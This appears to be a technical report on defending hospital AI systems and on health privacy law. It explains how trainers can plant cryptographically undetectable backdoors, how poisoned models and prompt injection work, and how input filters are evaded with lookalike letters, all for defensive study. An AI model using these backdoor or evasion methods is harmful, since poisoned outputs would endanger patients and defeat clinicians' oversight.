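Text is harder to filter, and Goh and colleagues consider it impractical for experts to screen a language model's whole training set. They recommend choosing reputable sources and testing the finished model for backdoors. They also expect realistic, multistep clinical cases to expose a poisoned model's faulty reasoning. Such tests might reveal misinformation that affects many answers, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test cases.

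### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered films by attacking it throughout training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change within the budget ε, usually with PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to reduce the model's error on the altered film. With ten PGD steps per film, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

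Wiedeman and Wang tested the method on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged, and attacked all the models in each ensemble at once. The attack strengths differ between the two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on clean ECGs | Under the weakest PGD attack | Under the next strongest |
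|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, four classes | Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% |
| One channel, four classes | Adversarial | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% |
| Twelve channels, nine classes | Ordinary | 80.3% | 33.0% | 13.5% |
| Twelve channels, nine classes | Adversarial | 58.4% | 40.4% | 21.8% |

On the simpler dataset, adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on clean data and greatly improved it under attack. On twelve-channel ECGs, which are closer to what a hospital records, it lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on clean data and raised it by 7 under the weakest attack. An attacker would have to alter about three-quarters of all ECGs before adversarial training gave the ensemble more correct answers overall, so it would be a bad trade for any hospital. Wiedeman and Wang suspect their networks were too small for the harder task, so a larger model might lose less accuracy.

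The protection also depends on the attacks used in training. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a conspicuous sticker on the film.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack might find a change that PGD missed. Randomised smoothing does give one. The hospital makes many copies of a film, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If a share *p* of the noisy copies get that answer (strictly, a cautious estimate of the share), no change smaller than

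$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the share into standard deviations on a bell curve, and is 2.33 for 99%. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

For the example hospital's films, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and 99% agreement give *R* = 0.58. The table compares this value of *R* with changes described earlier.

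| Change to a 224 × 224 film | Length | Certified at *R* = 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| One grey step on 40% of the pixels | 0.56 | Yes |
| One grey step on every pixel | 0.88 | No |
| White 4 × 4 square on a black corner | 4.0 | No |
| 0.02 on every pixel, the budget Finlayson and colleagues used | 4.5 | No |

To certify the last change at the same level of agreement, the hospital would need noise with σ = 1.9, nearly twice the range from black to white. No classifier could read a film under that much noise. The guarantee is also only that the answer won't change, so if the smoothed classifier misreads a film, it will give the same wrong answer after any change the guarantee covers.

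### Undetectable backdoors

A company that trains a model for the hospital has more power than a technician who can only add films to the archive. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find.

To plant a backdoor, the trainer produces a classifier $\tilde h$, which outputs −1 or 1, and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any film *x* into a very similar film *x′* for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no program running in feasible time can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model noticeably better than by guessing.

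The first construction works on any model, but hides the backdoor only from testers who can query the model without seeing its weights. It uses a digital signature:

1. The trainer creates a key pair and builds the public half into the model.
2. For every film, the model reads the lowest bits of certain pixels as a message and a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its answer. Otherwise it answers honestly.

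The trainer can write a valid signature into a film by changing each of those pixels by at most one grey step. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one film that triggers the backdoor, so a hospital could send the model millions of test films without triggering it. However, the signature check is easy to find for anyone with access to the weights, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026).

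The second construction withstands testers who can see everything. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) spells out that this includes every weight and the training data. The main example is a simple type of model:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

An honest trainer picks the vectors $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest one picks a secret vector *s* and then chooses each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to any film then moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

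$$\cos\left(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+s) + b_i)\right) \approx -\cos\left(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\right)$$

The whole sum changes sign, which reverses the answer. The trainer used the right data and procedure, and rigged only the random numbers $g_i$. To distinguish these from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

The theorem means that no acceptance test can clear a model from an untrusted trainer. It also undermines certificates of robustness, because a classifier with no adversarial inputs could be indistinguishable from one in which every film has an adversarial version. Further training on clean data may not help, since the signature backdoor can be built to survive it. If the vendor has to prove that it trained the model correctly, the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training.

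Ordinary tests can still catch careless backdoors, and the theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the proof for visible weights covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. It does not cover the example hospital's classifier, which has many trained layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that, for the cosine model, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as the trainer's, so the hidden backdoor gives the trainer no real advantage.

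Their own construction does give the trainer an advantage, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Most image classifiers train their first layer, so the construction doesn't apply to them. The backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output, and nobody without the secret can feasibly find such a pair. A developer could also use the secret honestly, by revealing it to prove that they trained the model.

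Backdoors are much harder to hide when the attacker can only poison labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model can learn a trigger rule from poisoned labels, a defender can learn it too. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used, and can then repeat the attacker's training procedure on those examples. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

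This result is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. A hospital that has never seen the trigger has no examples to learn from, and by the time it has collected hundreds of them, the backdoor may have harmed patients.

### Removal without detection

A hospital may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute a safe answer from a model that may contain a backdoor, provided the true answers follow a simple enough pattern.

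Suppose the correct score is a linear function of the film, and the hospital doesn't trust the model's score for a film *x\**. It picks two random films, *x* and *x′*, on a straight line with *x\** and at distances *t* and *t′* from it. If the model *f* scores both correctly, the score for *x\** must be

$$\frac{t' f(x) - t f(x')}{t' - t}$$

The hospital repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. It chooses each pair so that either film, on its own, is an ordinary random input. An attacker can't corrupt the model's answers on many such inputs without lowering its overall accuracy, which the hospital can measure. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it uses only films close to *x\**, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers on all of them.

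The basic method amplifies small errors. To guarantee a score within δ, it needs the model to be within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of input values. The factor 20*n* is 200 for a risk score with ten inputs and about a million for a film with 50,176 pixels. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, but a film sampled that way would look like static.

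The team proved similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. These methods might eventually protect a simple risk calculator, but they don't yet recover a safe answer from a deep network that reads X-rays.

### Prompt injection defences

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that injected instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or take actions. It recommends checking where retrieved text came from and running the tools in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. The framework from Goh and colleagues has four layers for a model in use. The last column gives one way each layer could fail in the example hospital.

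| Layer | What it does | Who is responsible | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Checks the user's identity and limits requests | Hospital IT security | A genuine clinician opens a note that contains the instruction |
| Input validation | Screens prompts, notes and web pages for known attacks | Developers | The attacker rewords the instruction |
| Output governance | Restricts the model's tools and filters its answers | Developers and clinical governance | The summary omits an allergy without using any tool |
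| Human oversight | Requires approval for important actions | Clinicians | The clinician trusts the summary |

Input filters are easy to evade. Goh and colleagues give the example of a question about the lethal dose of aspirin with some Latin letters replaced by similar-looking Cyrillic ones. Software can convert such letters back, but it can't list every way to phrase an instruction.

Developers can also try to keep instructions separate from retrieved text. They put each note between special markers, tell the model to treat everything inside as data, and delete any copies of the markers from the note. This helps, but the model still receives the instructions and the note as one sequence of tokens. Only its training discourages it from following instructions in the note, and training doesn't guarantee that it won't.

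A safer design takes some decisions away from the model. If ordinary software copies the allergy list from the patient's record to the top of every summary, no sentence in the admission note can keep a recorded penicillin allergy out of the summary. This works only for information that the hospital already stores in a structured form.

Least privilege limits the damage when the other defences fail. The summariser needs to read one patient's record at a time, so it shouldn't have permission to search everyone's. If it were then instructed to list all patients with HIV, it couldn't search for them. Goh and colleagues apply the same principle to a discharge assistant, which could draft a change to a patient's medication but would need a clinician's approval to make it.

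### Comparison of several models

Disagreement between models can indicate an attack, but many attacks transfer from one model to another. Wiedeman and Wang therefore trained the models in some ensembles to rely on different features by penalising similarity between their internal values and giving them different frequency bands of the ECG.

On the twelve-channel ECGs, this left accuracy on clean data unchanged at 80.3%. Under the weakest PGD attack, accuracy was lower than for the ordinary ensemble (24.4% against 33.0%), but far more of the wrong answers were flagged as uncertain (64% against 27%, averaged over all possible thresholds). There were also more false alarms on clean ECGs. The researchers also simulated sending the least certain cases to clinicians, but assumed that the clinicians would read every one correctly.

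Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader comparison called MEDLEY. A hospital would run models from different vendors, along with older versions of its own, and record how often they normally disagree. Staff would then investigate unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is unvalidated. They leave open how much it would cost to run, how many false alarms it would raise and how staff would distinguish poisoning from ordinary changes in medical practice.

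Even if MEDLEY works, it will detect some attacks better than others. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 films a month and its models normally disagree on 4% of them, or 400, give or take 20. If a poisoned model misses all 50 pneumonias among 1,000 patients from one demographic group, disagreements in that group could rise from about 40 to 90, which would be obvious. If an attacker puts a white square on ten films, the total rises from 400 to 410, which is within the normal variation.

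### Knowledge graphs and clinician approval

A hospital can also check a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Alber and colleagues proposed software that flags statements the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, although calculating it from the other two figures gives 80.3%. Either way, about one flag in five was a false alarm. The proportion would be much higher in a hospital where harmful output is rare. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the software wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. In a set of 1,000 summaries with ten harmful ones, it would then catch nine and also flag roughly 220 harmless ones.

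The graph contains general medical facts, so checking a summary against it could reveal a recommendation for a useless drug, but not a false claim that a particular patient has "condition X" or the omission of an allergy.

Goh and colleagues call human oversight the most critical layer and would require a clinician to approve any record change or referral before the software makes it. They don't measure how often clinicians would catch a manipulated request. The same injected line may have shaped both the summary and the proposed action, so the approval screen should show the original passages behind each proposal. Approval requests should also be rare enough for clinicians to read them, which would be hard if another check sent them 220 false alarms for every nine real ones.

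## What must be in place before patient data reach a cloud model?

A hospital can choose how many of these defences to buy, but it must comply with health privacy law. Before the example hospital uploads its first film, US law requires it to assess the risks, control who can read the data and sign a contract with the cloud provider. A hospital in Germany or France must also check where the servers are and which certificates the provider holds. US law doesn't strictly require encryption, although it is the safeguard procurement staff ask for first.

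### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule is the part of HIPAA that covers electronic PHI. It applies to health plans, claims clearinghouses, most healthcare providers, and the vendors that handle patient data for them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published it in 2003 and last revised it in 2013, without language models in mind. The current text, in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, doesn't name any product or algorithm. Organisations must ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their electronic PHI, and protect it against threats they can reasonably anticipate. When choosing how, they must consider their size and capabilities, their existing technology, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks.

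The first task is a risk analysis, which section 164.308 describes as an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to electronic PHI. The hospital can't do this without knowing where its PHI is. In the example system, those places would include the film archive, the training machines' disks, the prompt logs, the test sets and the vector store. Dhiman recommends updating the analysis whenever a model or a data flow changes. According to Amanna and Shinde, the lack of a thorough and ongoing risk analysis is a recurring theme in HHS's multi-million-dollar penalties.

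Section 164.312 then sets five technical standards.

| Standard | What the rule requires | One way to meet it in the example hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only people and programs with granted rights can reach the data | Separate account roles for the training job, the summariser and each clinician |
| Audit controls | The organisation records and examines activity in systems that contain PHI | A log of who opened which record, including through the summariser |
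| Integrity | Policies protect PHI from improper alteration or destruction | Hashes of stored films, and backups that everyday accounts can't overwrite |
| Authentication | The organisation verifies that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be | Logins with a second proof of identity |
| Transmission security | Technical measures guard data that cross a network | TLS for uploads and predictions |

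### Why encryption is "addressable"

Most of these standards come with more detailed specifications, which the rule labels either "required" or "addressable". Giving each user a unique ID is required. Encryption is addressable, both for stored data and for data in transit. So are the electronic checks that data haven't changed. For an addressable specification such as encryption, the hospital must follow these steps:

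1. Assess whether encryption is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its environment.
2. If it is, encrypt.
3. If it isn't, document why, and use an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable and appropriate.

HHS states in *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?* that encryption is not mandatory. An organisation can forgo both encryption and an alternative measure if it meets the standard in some other way and documents its reasons.

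A hospital that finds encryption reasonable has to use it, so "addressable" doesn't mean optional. A hospital would struggle to justify leaving its cloud archive unencrypted, because S3 encrypts new files by default. The flexibility matters more for old equipment. If a CT scanner can't encrypt its connection to the archive, the hospital could document that and restrict physical access to the network sockets instead.

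### Business associate agreements

Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles PHI for a hospital is a business associate. The hospital may let the vendor create, receive, store or transmit PHI only after the vendor gives written assurances that it will protect the data. Under section 164.314, the contract must require the vendor to follow the Security Rule, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and report security incidents, including breaches.

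The agreements form a chain. Suppose the hospital buys its summariser from a start-up that rents servers from AWS and sends prompts to another company's language model. The hospital signs an agreement with the start-up, which signs one with AWS and another with the model company. The hospital doesn't need its own contract with either subcontractor, but it would be wise to ask who they are.

Even if the hospital encrypts its films before uploading them and keeps the only key, HHS guidance treats the cloud provider as a business associate, because it maintains PHI on the hospital's behalf whether or not it can view it. HHS gives two reasons why encryption alone isn't enough. It doesn't keep data available in a disaster or stop malware from corrupting them, and it doesn't replace other safeguards, such as risk analysis and physical security for the servers. (Authenticated encryption would at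 least reveal the corruption, but it couldn't restore the film.)

The hospital and the cloud provider can divide the security work. For example, the hospital might control who logs in to view films, while the provider protects the administrative tools that run its storage and servers. HHS advises them to put this division in writing. The provider also must not block the hospital's access to its own data, for instance by cutting off the archive during a billing dispute.

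The hospital has to sign an appropriate agreement with the cloud host before it uploads patient data. Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016) describes a healthcare organisation that agreed to pay $2.7 million after it stored protected health information on a cloud server without such an agreement.

A contract for ordinary file storage may not be enough for machine learning. Dhiman wants agreements to cover model hosting, training, logging and evaluation explicitly. That seems sensible, because a vendor may use PHI only as its agreement and HIPAA's Privacy Rule allow. If the agreement doesn't mention test sets, for example, neither side can be sure whether the vendor may use PHI in them.

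### The exemption from breach notification

HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule probably leads more hospitals to encrypt than the Security Rule does, because it applies only to "unsecured" PHI. If someone steals a disk of films, the law presumes a breach and the hospital has to report it, unless the films were properly encrypted.

HHS guidance sets two conditions: the encryption must meet the relevant NIST guidelines, and the key must not have been breached. For data in transit, those guidelines cover TLS and virtual private networks, and HHS also accepts other methods validated under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products. HHS advises storing keys on a separate device or in a separate location from the data. The example hospital's key management service already keeps the master key separate from the data.

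The exemption applies to some of the incidents described earlier but not others. The table assumes that the hospital's encryption meets the guidelines.

| Incident | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a disk, and the master key is safe | Yes | The thief has only ciphertext |
| A thief steals a backup that includes the key file | No | The thief has the key too |
| An intruder with a stolen password reads films through S3 | No | S3 decrypts the films for the intruder |
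| An outsider reads prompt logs through a stolen engineer's account | No | The log store decrypts them |
| The summariser gives one patient's details to an unauthorised person | No | The encryption ended before the model wrote its answer |

HHS last reviewed this guidance in 2013, and it doesn't address the possibility that someone records an encrypted upload today and breaks the encryption years later. The hospital probably wouldn't know about the recording.

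### The 2025 proposal to make encryption mandatory

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes the first major revision of the rule since 2013. It would abolish the "addressable" category and require encryption at rest and in transit, with limited exceptions. HHS argues that encryption is now cheap and built into most software, so most organisations should already be using it.

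The proposal would also require multi-factor authentication and the division of networks into separate segments. Both address weaknesses that Amanna and Shinde describe in the Change Healthcare case. Other requirements, which HHS lists in a fact sheet, include:

- an inventory of technology and a map of how PHI moves through it, updated at least once a year
- an annual compliance audit
- vulnerability scans every six months and penetration tests every year
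- written procedures to restore important systems within 72 hours
- annual written verification from each vendor that it has the required technical safeguards.

Encryption would have to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards", which HHS doesn't define. Organisations would need to update their encryption as the standards change, and using an algorithm known to be insecure would break the rule. If cryptographers confirm that a common elliptic curve is broken, a hospital using it could fall out of compliance without changing anything. HHS also expects organisations to consider quantum computers in their risk analysis.

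The four kinds of exception cover equipment that can't encrypt, if the hospital has a plan to move the data elsewhere; patients who ask to receive their own records unencrypted; emergencies that make encryption infeasible; and medical devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The exception for devices covers those submitted to the FDA before 29 March 2023, and newer ones that the manufacturer no longer supports, provided the hospital has installed the manufacturer's updates. It also covers newer devices that are still supported, without that condition, because the FDA already reviews their security. In each case the hospital must compensate with other controls. The connection from a CT scanner to the archive, where Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans, could therefore stay unencrypted even under the stricter rule.

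HHS estimates that the changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Its list of ten costs for all regulated organisations includes multi-factor authentication, network segmentation and audits, but not encryption, which fits its view that encryption is already normal. It calculates that the rule would break even if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. The figures imply a cost of about $500 per affected person, so the rule would have to spare about 13 or 14 million people a year to break even.

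The proposal discusses AI but sets no rules specific to it. HHS confirms that HIPAA protects PHI in training data, prediction models and "algorithm data" that a regulated organisation maintains. It notes that generative models have repeated personal details from their training data, and warns that training on patient data could lead to impermissible disclosures. If AI software handles PHI, the organisation would have to list it in its inventory and consider in its risk analysis how much PHI the software can access, who receives the data and who sees the output.

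HHS then asks for comments on whether it has understood the risks of new technology. McGuireWoods' *HHS Proposed Rule May Enhance HIPAA Security but Leaves AI Questions Open* calls this a missed opportunity to set ground rules. But HHS's reading is already useful in one respect. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' data and the weights contain PHI, the hospital has to protect the model file as it would the records.

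### Delay until at least 2027

The proposal isn't law. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, current as of 9 July 2026, still labels encryption addressable, so web pages that describe it as mandatory under HIPAA are wrong.

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but the 2026 federal regulatory agenda now lists July 2027 and classifies the rule as a "long-term action" (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). Agencies use this label when they expect no action within 12 months, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people. The July 2027 date is an estimate, not a legal deadline (Clark Hill, *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*).

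The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports strong industry opposition but still calls a final rule likely in some form. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine suspect that HHS will keep only the less controversial parts that reduce risk the most. Encryption and multi-factor authentication seem good candidates, since many organisations already use both. The Change Healthcare attack, however, has renewed pressure for reform, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026).

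If HHS publishes the rule in July 2027 on the proposed terms, it will take effect 60 days later, and organisations will have another 180 days to comply. Encryption would then become mandatory around March 2028, though some existing vendor contracts could remain unchanged until late summer 2028. A hospital that signs a five-year cloud contract now should therefore allow for stricter rules during its term.

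### European rules on security and location

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats encryption much as HIPAA does. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art, and lists encryption as one measure to use where appropriate. Amanna and Shinde also point to Article 25, which requires organisations to build data protection into a system from the start.

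Location matters more in Europe, where a hospital needs a legal basis to send patient data outside the EU. The usual basis is either an "adequacy decision", in which the European Commission finds that the receiving country protects data well enough, or a set of standard contract clauses.

Encryption solves only part of the transfer problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has issued guidance on transfers to countries with excessive surveillance powers. It accepted strong encryption for backups stored in those countries if the keys remain in Europe or another trusted country, but could not identify a technical measure that would be sufficient when a cloud provider needs the data in plaintext. An ordinary cloud model processes data in plaintext, so a hospital that could lawfully keep encrypted backups in such a country might not be able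 to run its summariser there.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records for purposes that include training algorithms. Most of the relevant provisions are due to apply from 2029. Applicants will have to work inside a secure processing environment and will be able to download only non-personal data. It isn't obvious how the download rule will apply to a trained model, because a model that has memorised patients' names may contain personal data.

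Some countries add their own hosting rules. In Germany, section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code requires cloud services that process patient data to have an attestation under C5, a catalogue of cloud security criteria from the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office. Since July 2025, providers have needed a Type 2 attestation, according to Rödl & Partner (2025). A Type 1 attestation covers the design of the provider's controls on a given date, while for Type 2 auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period of time. The hospital must put in place the customer controls specified in the provider's C5 report, according to Inside Privacy's *Germany Enacts Stricter Requirements for the Processing of Health Data*.

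German law also restricts processing to Germany, the EU and countries with an adequacy decision. heise online's *Consultants* quotes one critic who argues that this restriction goes further than the GDPR allows and will hold back healthcare innovation.

France requires companies that host health data for others to hold a certificate called HDS, which builds on ISO 27001, a general security standard. The 2024 version of HDS requires these companies to store the data within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

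### What cloud certificates show

Cloud providers advertise many other certificates, and they cover quite different things.

| Name | What an outside assessor checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An auditor reports on the provider's controls for security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing | Whether the report covers the particular service the hospital uses |
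| ISO 27001 | Whether the organisation has a system for managing information security risks | How well each control works in practice |
| HITRUST | Whether an organisation meets a set of controls that combines HIPAA and other requirements | Whether HHS would agree that it complies with HIPAA |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security requirements for federal agencies | Whether a private hospital has configured the service properly |
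| FIPS 140-3 | Whether a cryptographic module, such as the hardware that stores master keys, meets federal requirements | Whether the surrounding software uses the module correctly |

FIPS 140-3, which replaced the FIPS 140-2 standard cited in HHS's breach guidance, is the only one of the five that deals specifically with cryptography. A hospital can use a validated module that implements AES correctly and still have an access policy that lets every employee decrypt the archive.

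The hospital should ask for the full SOC 2 or C5 report, not just the certificate or logo. The report lists the services it covers, any failures the auditors found, and the controls that customers must provide. None of these assessments tests whether the hospital's model classifies films correctly, either in normal use or under attack.

### Dhiman's five deployment patterns

Dhiman turns HIPAA's general requirements into five designs for clinical AI. Each reduces the exposure of PHI in a different way.

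| Pattern | When to use it | How it works | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified analytics zone | The task doesn't require patients' identities | Software removes identifiers before analysts receive the data | Names missed in notes, or re-identification from other details |
| Federated learning | Several hospitals want to train a model without pooling records | Each trains on its own data and shares protected updates | Updates or the shared model may leak information |
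| Confidential inference | The hospital doesn't fully control the machine that runs the model | A trusted execution environment receives the key only after attestation | Flaws in the hardware |
| PHI-minimising assistant | Clinicians ask questions about identifiable records | Software retrieves only the necessary records, filters answers and limits logs | Prompt injection and recovery of text from embeddings |
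| Synthetic data sandbox | Developers build and test software | A model generates artificial records, and tests check whether they resemble real patients too closely | The generator may reveal its training data |

Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 listed types of identifier or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. Properly de-identified data are no longer protected health information, so losing them generally doesn't trigger breach notification. Dhiman calls this one of the strongest practical arguments for removing identifiers as early as possible.

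Dhiman chooses between the patterns by asking whether the task needs identifiers, whether raw data cross an institutional or trust boundary, and whether people will use the system interactively with identifiable records. The pneumonia classifier doesn't need identifiers, so the hospital can train it in the de-identified zone. The hospital would have to remove names from the images as well as the file headers, because some scanners write them into the corner of the image. The summariser can't run in that zone because a clinician needs a summary of a particular patient's record. It fits the PHI-minimising pattern, with confidential inference if the hospital doesn't trust the host.

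Dhiman's example combines a tool that drafts consultation notes and a model that several hospitals train to predict when patients will deteriorate. Engineers develop the software with synthetic records. The hospitals train the prediction model by federated learning and analyse the results in a de-identified zone. The note-drafting tool limits which records it retrieves and runs in an enclave on a shared platform. Dhiman counts four of the paper's five patterns in this example, but it uses all five.

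Dhiman also lists the evidence an auditor would want for each pattern, such as the results of re-identification tests, records of key releases and the rules that limit which records an assistant can retrieve. This list may be the most useful part of the paper for a hospital, which can ask a vendor for these documents before buying. The patterns are conceptual, and Dhiman hasn't tested them in a working clinic. The six threats in the paper's main table all involve exposed data, so a hospital could follow the patterns carefully and still train its classifier on poisoned films.

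### Choices for the example hospital

The business associate agreement determines which cloud services the hospital can use for PHI. AWS lists the services its agreement covers, including S3 and SageMaker AI. An engineer who tries a new, unlisted AWS feature with PHI could break the agreement even if the feature encrypts everything. HIPAA doesn't require PHI to remain in the United States, so a US hospital can choose a region mainly on cost and speed if its contracts and risk analysis allow it. A German hospital would need a permitted region and a C5 report that covers both storage and machine learning.

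HIPAA doesn't specify who must hold the keys, so the example hospital can choose any of the arrangements described earlier. Using its own master key costs the hospital a little more than letting S3 manage the keys. Keeping the key outside AWS would suit backups better than films that a cloud model has to process.

The rule on audit controls requires the hospital to record activity in systems that contain PHI. It doesn't require the hospital to keep the full text of every prompt. The Privacy Rule's "minimum necessary" principle limits most uses and disclosures of PHI to what the task requires, so storing each prompt indefinitely in case an engineer finds it helpful would be hard to defend.

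Permission to train on PHI depends on who is training the model and why. HIPAA generally lets a hospital use its own records to improve its own care without asking each patient. Research meant to produce general knowledge usually needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A vendor that wants to improve a product for its other customers normally needs de-identified data or patients' authorisation. The hospital should state in the contract whether the vendor may de-identify the hospital's records for this purpose, because the vendor can't assume that permission.

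Small hospitals can afford encryption more easily than the security work that must accompany it. Cloud services include storage encryption and TLS. The risk analysis, audits, penetration tests and contract reviews require skilled people, and a hospital with 25 beds needs many of the same documents as one with 1,000. The current rule allows organisations to take size and cost into account. McGuireWoods expects that most organisations would have to comply in full with the 2025 proposal, and that the changes could burden smaller ones.

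A small hospital will therefore probably buy a finished product instead of building its own system on AWS. The vendor can spread the cost of a SOC 2 report or an enclave across many customers. Federated learning and differentially private training are less realistic, because the hospital would need its own machine learning staff. Even after buying a product, the hospital is still responsible for doing its own risk analysis and deciding which staff can use the tool.

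There is little firm evidence about how often privacy and hosting rules delay or reshape AI projects. Dhiman writes that HIPAA and the lack of shared engineering guidance constrain deployment, but gives no figures. PwC Germany's *The Digital Act permits the processing of health data in the cloud* describes a more concrete case, a 2025 transitional ordinance from the German health ministry that lets healthcare organisations use some cloud services without a C5 Type 2 report. The provider must meet several conditions, including already holding a certificate such as ISO 27001. The exception suggests that some important services were not ready on time, but it doesn't show how many of the affected services used AI or whether any hospital had to cancel a project.

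### Consumer health chatbots

HIPAA protection depends on who holds the data, so a record can lose it when a patient copies the record to another company. Five technology companies launched health-specific AI products between January and March 2026, according to IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*. The first product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, lets users upload medical records and connect fitness apps.

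OpenAI encrypts these data at rest and in transit, as CyberScoop reports, and has promised not to train its foundation models on them. But HIPAA doesn't apply when a patient uses the product, because OpenAI isn't acting for a hospital or insurer. Advocates quoted by The Record say that the copy of a record a patient shares with the chatbot loses HIPAA's protection. The United States has no general privacy law to fill the gap, the privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford notes in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

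The user has to rely mainly on the company's privacy policy and terms of service. MedCity News (2026) points out that business customers can negotiate a business associate agreement, choose where the company stores their data and control their own encryption keys, while consumers can't. Regulators may still act against a company that breaks its promises, but the company writes those promises and can usually change them.

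Patients are free to share their own records with a chatbot. But a clinician who pastes a patient's admission note into a personal chatbot account would normally be disclosing the hospital's PHI unlawfully, however well the chatbot company encrypts it.

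## Do the rules require protection against adversarial inputs and poisoning?

Privacy law mainly governs who may see and use patient data. The safety of a model's answers falls mostly under medical device law and, in Europe, the AI Act. Article 15 of the AI Act is the only binding provision covered here that names both adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. US agencies and standards bodies have described both attacks, but only in drafts and voluntary documents.

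### Section 524B and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to companies that ask the FDA to authorise a "cyber device". This is a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A pneumonia classifier sold as a cloud service would qualify. The company must submit:

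- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components.

The section doesn't mention AI, adversarial inputs or poisoning. The list of components is also of limited help against a poisoned model, because it can show which version of an image-processing library the classifier uses but not who labelled the training films.

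FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February, explains how companies can meet these duties. It isn't binding, and companies may take another approach that satisfies the law. It sets security objectives for all devices, including those that use AI or cloud services: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. A classifier that labels any film with a white square "normal" could still meet all of these objectives.

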